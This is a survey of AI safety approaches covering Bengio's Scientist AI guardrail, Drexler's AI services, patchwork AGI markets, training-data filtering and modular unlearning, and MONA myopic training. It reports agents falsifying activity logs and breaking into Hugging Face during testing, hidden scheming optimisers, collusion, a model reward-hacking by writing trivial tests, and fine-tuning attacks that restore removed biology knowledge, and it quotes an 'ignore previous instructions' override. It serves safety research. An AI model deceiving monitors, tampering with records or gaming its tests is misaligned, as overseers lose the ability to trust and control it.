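A predictor could follow all these rules in training and still come out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, over a whole deployment, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with never answering at all. They prove that, at any point in training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

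The predictors that random initial weights could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous share. The proof is short. After training, each band's dangerous share is at most C_bad times its initial share, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall dangerous share is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than that either.

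To use invented numbers, if R_shell is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) and training can multiply the dangerous share by at most 1,000 (C_bad), the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. But if R_shell is the same and training makes every predictor in that band dangerous, C_bad is a trillion and the bound is 1, which is true of any probability. A tiny R_shell is therefore not reassuring on its own, because the smaller it is, the more training can multiply it.

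Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all, before the harm occurs. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this calculation an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

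But the number is so small only because the mistakes are treated as independent. A predictor with one false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could make all 10,000 mistakes because of it. If one predictor in 10,000 held that belief, and it was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁴. Bengio and colleagues agree that a systematic misreading like this would make a predictor dangerous, but argue that it must be rare, partly because it would conflict with paraphrases and related statements in the data.

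The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in training specifically favours dangerous predictors. Training makes accurate predictors far more common, but this doesn't raise C_bad, which compares predictors with equal loss. Dangerous predictors could still become more common if they happened to share some property that training favours.

Nobody can currently compute either number. Sampling doesn't help much, because a randomly initialised network will almost never land in the low-loss bands where trained predictors end up. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

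Their simpler fallback is that, with enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and then neither number matters. But this assumes that the guardrail makes the posterior safe to use, and small risks can add up even when every answer passes the check. Suppose each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, far below a threshold of 0.5, and that these increases are additive. After 1,000 answers, a one-in-a-million chance of harm would rise to about 2%. A real deployment would need a risk budget for the whole period as well as a check on each answer.

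### Whether a predictor could acquire goals anyway

The best-known worry is that training could produce a hidden optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own goal and gives good predictions only as a means to it. Bengio and colleagues reply that, to do harm, it would have to get safety judgements wrong in a coordinated way. The loss penalises those errors, and the safety bound covers them whatever their cause. In the 2025 paper they add that including goals makes a theory longer, which lowers its prior probability. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut that probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate scheme would need many more bits. A theory with a schemer in it would therefore have to explain the data much better to make up for its extra length.

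That penalty may be smaller than it looks. A system that predicts people well already contains detailed models of how people plan and deceive, so using one of them might take few extra bits. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly worried that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply what it had learned to itself. The commenter also thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest.

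Another participant, giving their own version of the case for the approach, answered that whether a system becomes an agent depends on how developers select its outputs. At one extreme, developers might train a system on a company's share price over several years, with constant feedback from the world. A competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other extreme, they score each output directly and ignore its effects. An agent could still emerge by accident, but this seems much less likely. The critic accepted that there is a spectrum and that the proposals push away from agency, but expected the safeguards to break down at superhuman levels.

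This seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "safe by design". A third commenter noted that if learning without agency is less efficient, developers will need more computation to reach the same ability. The extra computation might make hidden agency more likely, which could offset the benefit of learning without agency. Only experiments could settle which effect is larger.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

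A predictor with no goals can still affect events. For example, a bank might have a 5% chance of failing if the public forecast is low, and a 90% chance if the forecast is high enough to make depositors panic. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate once published. If the predictor can choose between them, its choice changes how likely the bank is to fail.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating publication as an action whose effects the predictor must forecast. A forecast is consistent if the predictor would still give it after accounting for its publication. When several forecasts are consistent, the scaffold chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. If none is consistent, it can choose the one that comes closest. None of this feeds back into training, so the predictor is not rewarded when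 a forecast comes true.

The solution moves the choice to whoever writes the criteria. That is an improvement, because people can read and dispute the criteria, but whoever writes them for a bank or an election would have a lot of power.

The forum critic raised a subtler version of this problem. Several models of the world might fit the data equally well and give different answers to every question, and a superintelligent system could exploit the choice between them without anyone noticing. A true posterior averages over all the models that fit, so it leaves no such choice. But a real predictor only approximates the posterior, so the objection still applies to its remaining errors.

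### Whether the answers match what the model has learned

A model might represent a fact internally and still give a different answer. Researchers call the problem of getting the fact out "eliciting latent knowledge". There is some evidence that models do represent truth internally. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks truth, and made the model's answers more truthful by adjusting that activity. The model's answers didn't always agree with this internal signal. "Truth" here means consistency with most of the training data, which is a poor guide when most people are wrong.

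Scientist AI is meant to let people query its knowledge directly. It treats questions about what is true separately from questions about what people say, and its explainer has to state the reasons it relies on. Those reasons affect the accuracy of the predictions in training, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues admit that this only partly solves the problem. A network could have beliefs that no sentence in its language expresses, and the explainer would never state them. Here they rely on the safety bound, arguing that hidden beliefs are dangerous only if they lead to coordinated errors.

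Computing the posterior exactly would also take far too much computation. The 2025 paper compares searching for good theories to searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where a searcher can guess where to look next but can never be sure of having found every peak. Bengio and colleagues argue that approximation makes the predictor less accurate but gives it no reason to influence the world, and that the guardrail should use a wider safety margin when the error could be large.

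The accuracy argument is weakest for adversarial questions, where a guardrail needs it most. The 2026 paper assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will receive in use, and derives from this that confident mistakes become rare. It gives no rate of convergence, so nobody knows how much computation it would take to make them rare. The few questions not covered by the assumption also matter, because an untrusted agent trying to get past the guardrail will not send typical ones. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their argument, but they expect the rewriting step to give some protection, since it would turn "ignore previous instructions" into a record that somebody wrote those words.

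### What is still missing

The safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. It also assumes that nobody has manipulated the data.

Parts of the system exist only as requirements. The most important is the rewriting step. Bengio and colleagues specify what its output must look like but give no finished algorithm. The step would have to process something like the whole internet and label each record as an observation or a claim. If it mislabelled a false claim as an observation, the predictor would treat the claim as fact.

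LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. Bengio described two sets of experiments in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours (2026) summarised in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. In the first, LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning gives up the mathematical guarantees but could show fairly quickly whether a model can become more honest without losing ability.

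LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while a frontier model would cost billions. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. The funding gap matters even if LawZero only wants to build a guardrail. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, and by that standard a small Scientist AI could not supervise GPT-6 Astra.

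### From guardrail to agent

LawZero's first intended product is a guardrail for other companies' agents. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new vulnerability, and the software around the agent compares those estimates with preset limits before allowing the installation.

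This works only if the guardrail gets accurate information about what the agent does. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had developed ways to make the activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio therefore want to combine the predictor with strict permissions, independent checks and a silent monitor. The monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and would never query the agent or change its inputs, because a capable agent might behave differently if it noticed it was being watched.

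The next step would be to turn the predictor into an agent. The scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal and stay safe, then choose among the actions that score well. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantees if developers modify the training. The 2026 paper doesn't include a proof of this, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a current research direction.

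An agent searching for the best action will also find the predictor's mistakes, a problem that doesn't arise with a predictor alone. Suppose the predictor badly underestimates the danger of one plan in 10,000. An agent that considers a million plans will find about 100 of these, and they will tend to score well because their danger is underestimated. The 2025 paper recognises the risk that an agent will find loopholes when its goal is hard to achieve safely, and proposes rejecting plans that depend on very improbable assumptions. Bengio also suggests using the same model as both agent and guardrail, so that the agent has no reason to trick its supervisor, but the guardrail would then miss the same dangers as the agent.

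Some critics doubt that a system without agency can do good science. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that observation alone can't distinguish cause from correlation, so an AI has to act to learn which is which. Observation alone is indeed not enough, but the AI doesn't have to run the experiments itself. Its data would include the results of many experiments that people have already run, and in the 2025 paper's proposal it also suggests new ones for people to carry out, chosen for how much they would reduce its uncertainty. This is slower than letting an AI run its own laboratory. The post also points out that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it.

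The slowness may be the bigger problem. A listener commenting on Wiblin's interview compared an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim with one whose AI holds the gun. The second army has the advantage even if both AIs understand the battle equally well, and the listener expected the same in business. Bengio expects that a model that learns the causes of things will handle unfamiliar situations better than current models do, and so may be more capable, but this is untested. Another listener thought Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligence, when developers would have time to build it carefully. Bengio also wants international agreements, ideally starting with a coalition of democracies that would develop advanced AI together and share the benefits.

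## Many specialised services instead of one general agent

Bengio's design keeps a single general system but removes its goals, whereas Eric Drexler proposed doing without the single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people could get everything they want from AGI from a growing collection of AI services, each doing one kind of job, such as translating text or designing a circuit. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The collection can become fully general because one of its services develops new ones. If no service can yet read X-rays of horses, a vet can ask the development service to make one.

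Drexler meant this partly as a forecast and partly as advice. Companies already sold AI as separate services in 2019, and he thought they could continue to do so even as AI reached superhuman levels, and that this would be safer.

### Bounded tasks

A service in Drexler's sense delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. A translation program, for example, receives a text, returns another text and stops. Limiting a service's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge. An ideal translator would have extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, because people write about those things, but would use it only to translate.

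Many AI safety researchers worry that an agent with almost any long-term goal would try to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it reach the goal. A translation system that has to finish in two seconds gains nothing from owning a data centre next year. Developers who optimise it for speed and quality will also tend to remove any computation that doesn't help it translate. Drexler writes that such components would have no spare time to think about taking over the world.

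The collection of services can include agents among its products. A self-driving car acts in the world, but its software can stay unchanged between updates. A separate development centre does the learning by pooling the experience of thousands of cars, then tests an update and sends it out. Drexler thinks people confuse competence with the ability to learn because human experts have both, but an engineer who could no longer form new memories might still solve hard problems.

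This is less reassuring for systems that learn or plan while in use. A model with an external memory can pick up new information and revise its plans without changing its weights, as current coding agents routinely do.

### AI research without a self-improving agent

Drexler thought runaway progress did not require the classic self-improving agent, an AI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent and uses the extra intelligence to do so again. In ordinary AI research, some people design training methods while others build tests or chips, and none of them needs to be able to do every job. AI can take over these tasks one at a time. The better methods that result go into the next generation of research tools, so the technology improves itself even though no single program does. By 2017 researchers had automated some narrow parts of the work, such as the search for better network architectures.

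The effect of automation can stay small for a long time and then become very large. Suppose a project has ten equally long steps, done one after another, and automation makes each step it is applied to 100 times faster. Automating one step makes the project only 1.1 times faster. Automating nine makes it about 9 times faster, and automating the tenth makes it 100 times faster.

Drexler didn't expect human oversight to hold this back much. He argued that basic research produces algorithms, which do nothing in the world until someone builds them into an application. Applications need close human guidance, but developers would want that anyway, to find out what their customers need. The claim about basic research looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while still in testing, so the harm came from inside the development process.

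### Designing a drug as a chain of services

Drexler's main worked example is engineering design. One service discusses the project with the client, a second turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. He also discusses medical research, where he thinks investment decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical use need strong human oversight. The table applies both to a hypothetical project to develop a new antibiotic.

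| Service | What it receives | What it cannot do | What people decide next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviewer | The research director's wishes | Start any other service | The director approves a brief: a pill for resistant bladder infections |
| Specifier | The approved brief | Change the brief | Scientists set limits on toxicity, potency and cost |
| Generator | The limits and a library of known molecules | Order chemicals or contact anyone | Nothing yet; the candidates go straight to the scorer |
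| Scorer | The candidates, without their origin | Alter a molecule | Chemists choose ten from a shortlist |
| Critics | The ten molecules and their scores | Approve anything | A safety officer decides which ones the laboratory may make |
| Laboratory controller | Recipes for the approved molecules | Make anything else | Regulators and an ethics committee decide whether to allow trials |
| Trial monitor | Patients' results, without names | Change a treatment | Doctors and regulators continue or stop the trial |

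Drexler recommends that advisory systems offer several options with different trade-offs instead of picking a winner. Suppose molecule A cures 95% of patients at $40 each, B cures 90% at $5, and C cures 88% at $20. The scorer drops C, because B is both cheaper and more effective, and the chemists choose between A and B. This way, nobody has to tell the scorer how many dollars a cure is worth. Developers should also train the scorer on how well options turn out if people choose them, not on whether people accept its advice, because training on acceptance would reward manipulation.

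The critics are there because any single service might be wrong or even deceptive. Drexler argues that AI systems will find it hard to collude if they are numerous, differ in training, information and roles, and keep no memory of earlier cases. The differences matter more than the number. If five critics err independently and each misses a dangerous molecule half the time, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If the five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the figure stays near 50%.

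The table lists only what each service receives during the project. A generator built from a general language model could also draw on what it had learned in training, which might include laboratory procedures and how companies monitor AI. Hiding the client's brief from it would then achieve less than Drexler hoped, though the generator still couldn't order chemicals.

The chain also doesn't protect people from its own client. A research director who wanted a poison could ask for one, and Drexler accepts that AI services could empower people who mean harm. He suggests, among other things, monitoring the kinds of task a system draws on, so that work on neurotoxins for delivery in food, for example, would trigger a warning.

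### Drexler's view after language models

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide the specialised services. Four years later, he acknowledged that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated, because one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his account fitted the facts, since companies adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions. He believed that general ability makes specialised services easier to build.

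He conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would add much complexity and little value. Language models then showed that one system can have a great many abilities. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be safer or more useful than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

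By June 2025, Drexler's essay series *AI Prospects* was describing even the generalist as a specialised role within a larger ecosystem of AI. This makes the theory difficult to test. If a general model counts as a specialist, it is hard to think of an outcome that would contradict the forecast. His advice to developers is easier to assess, because he still recommends dividing work into bounded tasks and keeping the connections between them visible. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a long-time admirer, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one cornerstone of his thinking. That fits his complaint in 2019 that researchers kept picturing advanced AI as a kind of person with its own plans.

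### Whether one general learner does better

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do everything. But Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on CAIS* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

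Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise that impression as he went, and he couldn't see how to divide this work between an understanding service and a writing service. He didn't object to an AGI made of parts, only to requiring that people specify or understand them, because a system that learns its own internal divisions will usually perform better.

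Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, made a similar prediction in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019). He expected collections of services to come first and unified systems to overtake them at most tasks. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from data had already beaten systems assembled from separate components.

Drexler answered that this evidence concerned single tasks. General ability consists of many tasks with different inputs and outputs, so a system has no single task to learn from end to end. Learning organic chemistry, for example, helps little with learning ancient Greek, and vice versa.

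On this point Shah and Ngo have turned out to be mostly right. Predicting text is a single training task that covers both chemistry and Greek, and the models that do it have replaced many separate language systems. In the forum discussion *EY seems to have interpreted AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence*, one participant took CAIS to predict that general services would give poorer returns than specialised ones, which has not happened. Drexler more accurately predicted how companies would build finished products. A coding agent, for example, is a general model connected to search tools, test programs and often other copies of itself. Shah later suggested that people would keep using structured assemblies for the hardest tasks of the day, and that single systems would take over those tasks as data and computation grew. This seems to be roughly what has happened since.

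Ngo also asked who would combine the services. An overseer that assigns work for a long, complicated project needs a broad understanding of the world, and if it acquired a goal of its own, it could use every other service to pursue that goal. Drexler holds that coordination is a service too, but then someone has to divide the overseer into bounded pieces, and Ngo doubts the result would be competitive.

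He expected companies to remove the people as well, arguing that there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. Drexler replies that strategic decisions are seldom urgent, that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that senior people will want to keep their authority. His reply is convincing for chief executives but much less so for the chemists in the table, who have little power to defend and whose employer would save money by letting the scorer choose.

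In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why someone in a hurry wouldn't connect a few services to get an AGI. A planning service might work for an hour and stop, yet its plan for curing cancer could still involve deceiving or killing people. Shah accepted that the danger would move from the service into the plan, but thought it would be easier to deal with there because people can read a plan. Dai worried that someone in a hurry wouldn't read it. Drexler wrote that someone would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that good actors would first use advanced services to strengthen their defences, but they would have little time to do so if AGI came soon after those services.

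### How uneven the services would be

In *How lumpy AI services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) recalled that Marx and Engels had expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. Progress is "lumpy" when it comes from a few big advances and smooth when it comes from many small ones. If AI progress is smooth, many firms can each lead in some service and none can dominate, but if one advance improves nearly every service at once, its owner might dominate.

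In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson doubted that AI progress would be lumpy enough for AI to arrive without much warning. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, which looks far too long now. His doubt about lumpiness has held up better, since the length of the tasks that agents can finish has grown along a fairly regular, though very steep, curve. But the services themselves are lumpier than that curve suggests, because thousands of products depend on general models from a handful of companies, and a new model can improve all of them in the same week or give them all the same fault.

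### AGI from a network of lesser agents

Drexler offered the collection of services as an alternative to an AGI agent, though he warned that connected services might start to behave like one. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat that possibility as a route to AGI likely enough to need its own safeguards. They call the result "patchwork AGI", a network that is generally intelligent although none of its members is.

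In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A sends B to find news and company filings, C extracts revenue and income from the filings, D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results. A network that could do the same for nearly every kind of cognitive work would amount to an AGI.

Patchwork AGI could arise without anyone deciding to build it. Most jobs don't justify the price of the best model, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, and common communication protocols let those agents find and hire one another. The network might improve gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning the work. It might also include people, and if the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. In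 the drug project, people would then be the ones providing bounded services.

Such a network would be a problem for rules like Aguirre's, which rate a system by its autonomy, generality and capability. Each agent could be weak in at least one of these while the network was strong in all three. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring groups of agents. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that a group can complete but its members can't complete alone, and look for stable, tightly connected clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core".

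### Governing agents through a market

Their safeguards would confine agents to a controlled market, with four layers of protection.

- The market's own rules would give every agent an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, restrict it to registered roles and check its outputs before they reach the outside world. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity surged.
- Entry standards would require each agent to resist manipulation and to stop when an authorised person orders it to.
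- Human and automated monitors would search for collusion and sudden jumps in ability. They would keep some of their thresholds secret so that agents couldn't stay just below them.
- Outside the market, governments and insurers would assign liability, set premiums according to risk and prevent any group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

The system would rely partly on prices to control how agents behave. An agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant material would pay a high fee, because the redundancy would make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before accepting a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.

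If an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, its bond must exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable. At a 5% chance, the bond must exceed $200,000, which many honest small firms couldn't afford. Without good detection, the scheme will therefore favour the large players that the fourth layer is supposed to restrain. A bond also won't deter an agent that values its goal more than money.

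Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, so every useful connection is also a possible escape route, and a busy market could produce far more actions than people can check. A human or AI that captured the central machinery could switch off the protections. Safety checks also take time and computation, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. To counter this, they propose a safety certificate that would let careful agents charge more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which sets out a governance framework for economies of AI agents, lists the same problem as a gap in its own design, because its rules against monopoly don't stop the market from penalising safe agents.

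Tomašev and colleagues still think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a neural network. Drexler makes much the same case for services.

### Agent teams in 2026

The agent teams that companies use in 2026 only partly resemble this market. Typically one copy of a general model divides a job among other copies, or a few related models, all working for the same customer. The models split the work, as Drexler expected, but they are generalists. They don't trade with one another, and they have no separate owners who could lose a bond or a reputation.

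The individual agents have also become much more capable. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours, but the best now finish tasks that take a person about a week. The first AGI is therefore less likely to be a patchwork of agents that each fall well short of AGI. A team of agents can still do more than any one member because it can work on many parts of a problem at once and keep track of more material.

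Shared origins may make a team easier to coordinate, but they also undermine Drexler's argument against collusion, which depends on differences between agents. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face cited its peers' example, and some tried to falsify the activity record. Tomašev and colleagues want a ledger that nobody can alter, but it would also preserve any false entries. The machines that execute the commands must therefore produce the record, and the agents must not be able to tamper with it. Limits on permissions and a reliable way to stop every subprocess would also work in a team with a single owner, where bonds and reputations would have little effect.

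## General systems with limits built in

Drexler would replace one general agent with many limited services, while other researchers would keep the single general system and set firm limits on specific aspects of it. On this view, a model that can draft contracts, debug software and plan experiments may be safe enough if it doesn't know how to make a pathogen, or if its training never rewards multi-step schemes. Researchers have tried to limit what a system knows, how far ahead it learns to plan, how hard it optimises and what it may do without a proof of safety. A developer could combine these limits, since they protect against different risks.

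### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

AI companies usually train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. But the weights still contain knowledge about weapons, and anyone who has downloaded them can undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. A developer can instead filter the training data to try to keep that knowledge out of the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. Their filter checked every document against a list of technical terms and cleared about 91%. The strict version removed the rest. A milder version, used for the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small language model, which restored those that weren't about dangerous biology. Filtering added less than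 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone making bioweapons would need. They had to repair the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the repaired test, the filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, but they did about as well on other subjects.

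O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood all 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within several hundred. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly broke the other safeguards they tested, but it didn't affect the filtered models.

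Running 10,000 steps is not hard for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get than the computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This gives some protection against a lone attacker, but only until somebody assembles and shares such a collection.

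When the researchers put a passage containing the missing knowledge in the prompt, filtered models answered questions about as well as unfiltered ones. This is a serious weakness for agents, which routinely search the web and could find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same passage without the model, but a model might still help that person apply it. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and it did stop models from using the passage. No combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

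Filtering also seems to remove facts but not tendencies. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents but can pick up a tendency from almost anything. If so, filtering is mainly a defence against misuse, and a developer could not expect to remove a model's inclination to resist shutdown by deleting the documents that mention it.

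It is also unclear how well filtering would work on a much more capable model. The unfiltered model in these experiments reached only about 50% on the original test. A system that can do research-level science might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter left in.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers. A company could train a separate model for each type of customer, but this would be far too expensive for frontier models. Several groups have therefore tried to collect the dangerous knowledge in one part of a network, so that the company can remove that part for most users and keep it for a few.

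Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made knowledge of a chosen topic removable by letting text on that topic change only a reserved set of weights. They removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some documents were mislabeled, their method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the training data did.

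*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, adds one small module per topic to each layer of the network, beside a large core. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the core does so only part of the time. A company can then switch that module off for a customer who doesn't need virology.

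An 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching modules off worked about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, and took a fifth of the compute. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions.

GRAM did best when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues score a model on a topic by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that topic equally well, so 0 means the topic was completely removed and 1 means nothing was removed. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed topics, compared with 0.85 for filtering. The researchers think that once a module begins to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of the unlabelled virology text.

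A model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant. Some of its remaining ability is probably general skill with language, which helps a model predict text about anything. Removal also improved as the researchers went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But they used only about half a million tokens when they tried to restore the lost knowledge, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

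Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tackled that last problem using models that other developers had already trained. Their method, REX, is for "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. REX copies the experts that the router uses more for dangerous text than for ordinary text, and weakens the originals. It then trains the copies only on dangerous text and the originals only on ordinary text. Finally, it deletes the copies and lightly applies RMU, an existing method for removing knowledge from models, to what remains.

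Jin and colleagues compared this with RMU alone, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Original | REX, before fine-tuning | REX, after | RMU alone, before fine-tuning | RMU alone, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
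| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

Most of the knowledge came back with RMU alone, even though the researchers had removed the life sciences from the fine-tuning data, but much less came back with REX. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by about five points, and most of that loss was in biology and health.

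However, the comparison favors REX more than it appears to. Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that anything dangerous the model relearned would tend to go into those experts. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the experts and would be training the remaining weights directly.

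The deletion also accounts for less of the drop in score in some models than in others. On Intern-S2, deleting the copied experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the clean-up with RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. That may be why Intern-S2 relearned the most, since RMU is the part that fine-tuning easily reverses.

### Learning to plan only one step ahead

An agent that knows no virology could still cheat on its task. When developers train an agent on long tasks and reward it for the final result, it can learn to take early steps that serve only to make cheating possible later. Each step may look innocent to a person checking it. Limiting the agent's planning horizon removes the reward for such preparations.

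Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter developed this idea extensively in a 2020 design called Boxed Myopic AI. An operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, gives it tasks and rewards its answers. The agent plans only to the end of the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. It will have collected all its reward before any change to the outside world can matter, so it gains nothing by making one. But it can still gain by manipulating the operator, and it can't run a project that needs contact with anything outside the room.

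*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies a less drastic version to ordinary training. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t earns credit for everything that follows:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

Under MONA it earns only the immediate reward and an approval score:

rₜ + aₜ

The approval score aₜ is an overseer's estimate, made at the time, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

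In one of the experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were very easy to pass. Under MONA, the overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the model got no credit for writing tests that its program later passed, so it kept writing useful ones.

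For example, suppose the model's programs pass 60% of the time if its tests are demanding and 99% of the time if they are trivial. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.60 or 0.99, so it favours trivial tests. If the overseer gives demanding tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, MONA favours demanding tests, whatever the later pass rate.

In that experiment, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the reward it was trained for but wrote better programs. A lower reward matters more when the reward is accurate and the overseer's judgement isn't. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first thought was a mistake, but it helped win the game. AlphaGo had learned from the results of games, whereas an overseer who shared the commentators' opinion would have trained it not to play that move. Training with MONA loses such discoveries, which are a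 large part of what people hope to get from superhuman AI.

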